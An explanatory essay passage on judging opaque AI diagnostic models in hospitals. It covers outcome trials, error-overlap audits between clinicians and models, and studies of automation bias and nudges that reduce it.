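Medicine already uses many things that doctors do not fully understand. Researchers still debate how paracetamol relieves pain, but doctors prescribe it because trials show that it works. Few nurses could explain the electronics in a blood-glucose meter. By this reasoning, a hospital should judge an opaque model by what happens to patients, and demanding an explanation could deny them a useful tool.

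This is a good argument when outcome evidence exists. If a large randomised trial shows that patients do better when an opaque checker reviews their scans, a hospital has a strong reason to use it. But Abulibdeh and colleagues found that very few AI devices have such evidence.

Trial results also stay valid longer for a drug than for software. A paracetamol tablet made next year will contain the same molecule, while a software update or a new scanner can change a model's answers. A nurse can test a glucose meter at any time with a solution of known concentration. A hospital can similarly test a model on scans whose correct answers it knows, but good results on those scans do not guarantee good results on unusual ones.

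Evidence from patient outcomes is weakest for rare, severe errors, because a trial with several thousand patients may not include any. Some of these errors, such as a tenfold overdose, are easy to describe in a rule. A hospital can therefore use trials to judge an opaque model's usual performance and add readable rules to catch the dangerous mistakes that someone can specify in advance.

### The clinician as a checker

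Radiologists' judgment is also partly opaque, because nobody can fully explain how they recognise a faint bleed. But people and models often fail for different reasons. A tired radiologist may overlook a bleed that software would find, while a model may call every infant's kidney obstructed because the images arrived as PNG files, which no radiologist would do.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure how far these errors overlap before they adopt a language model. Clinicians diagnose each case without seeing the model's answer, the model diagnoses it from the same information, and reviewers compare both with a reference. The paper illustrates the audit with invented results for 1,000 cases:

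| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

If their errors were independent, the model and the clinicians would both be wrong in about 7 cases. They were both wrong in 15, roughly twice as many, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.10. The clinicians were right in 60 of the 75 cases that the model got wrong, so their catch rate would be 80% if they judged every case without the model's influence.

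Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. This pair would fail, even though the clinicians could catch most of the model's mistakes. The limit is also hard to meet. By the paper's calculation, even a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The catch rate is a more practical basis for the decision, together with the separate limit on shared errors that the paper recommends for cases where a mistake could cause serious harm.

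They know of no hospital that has published such a table from its own cases. The nearest evidence, from written cases, suggests that a clinician usually differs more from a model than a second model does. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 case descriptions in which errors varied more between physicians and language models than among the models.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five AI systems with physicians on 150 primary-care cases. All five systems gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician who answered was also wrong. Eight cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that a clinician may be least useful as a checker when every available model is wrong.

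### Automation bias

An overlap audit shows what clinicians can catch when they work alone. In practice, they often see the model's answer first and may accept it too readily (*automation bias*).

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%, so as checkers they would have caught only about a fifth of the errors. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so these results may not apply to a real product.

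Training does not seem to stop physicians from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half, averaged over all six cases. If the wrong advice affected only the three cases it concerned, the loss on those was about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

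Other models may be able to reduce this effect by warning the clinician. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and the rating models might be more likely to share ChatGPT's natural mistakes.

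The clinician can also influence the model. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. They recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before seeing the model's, and that an independent second clinician settle disagreements. If the hospital wants two separate opinions, the model should not see the clinician's answer either.

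Working this way loses much of the time AI could save, because a clinician has to assess every case in full. A hospital that cannot do this for every case could do it for a random sample, which would also show how many more errors clinicians miss when they see the model's answer first.
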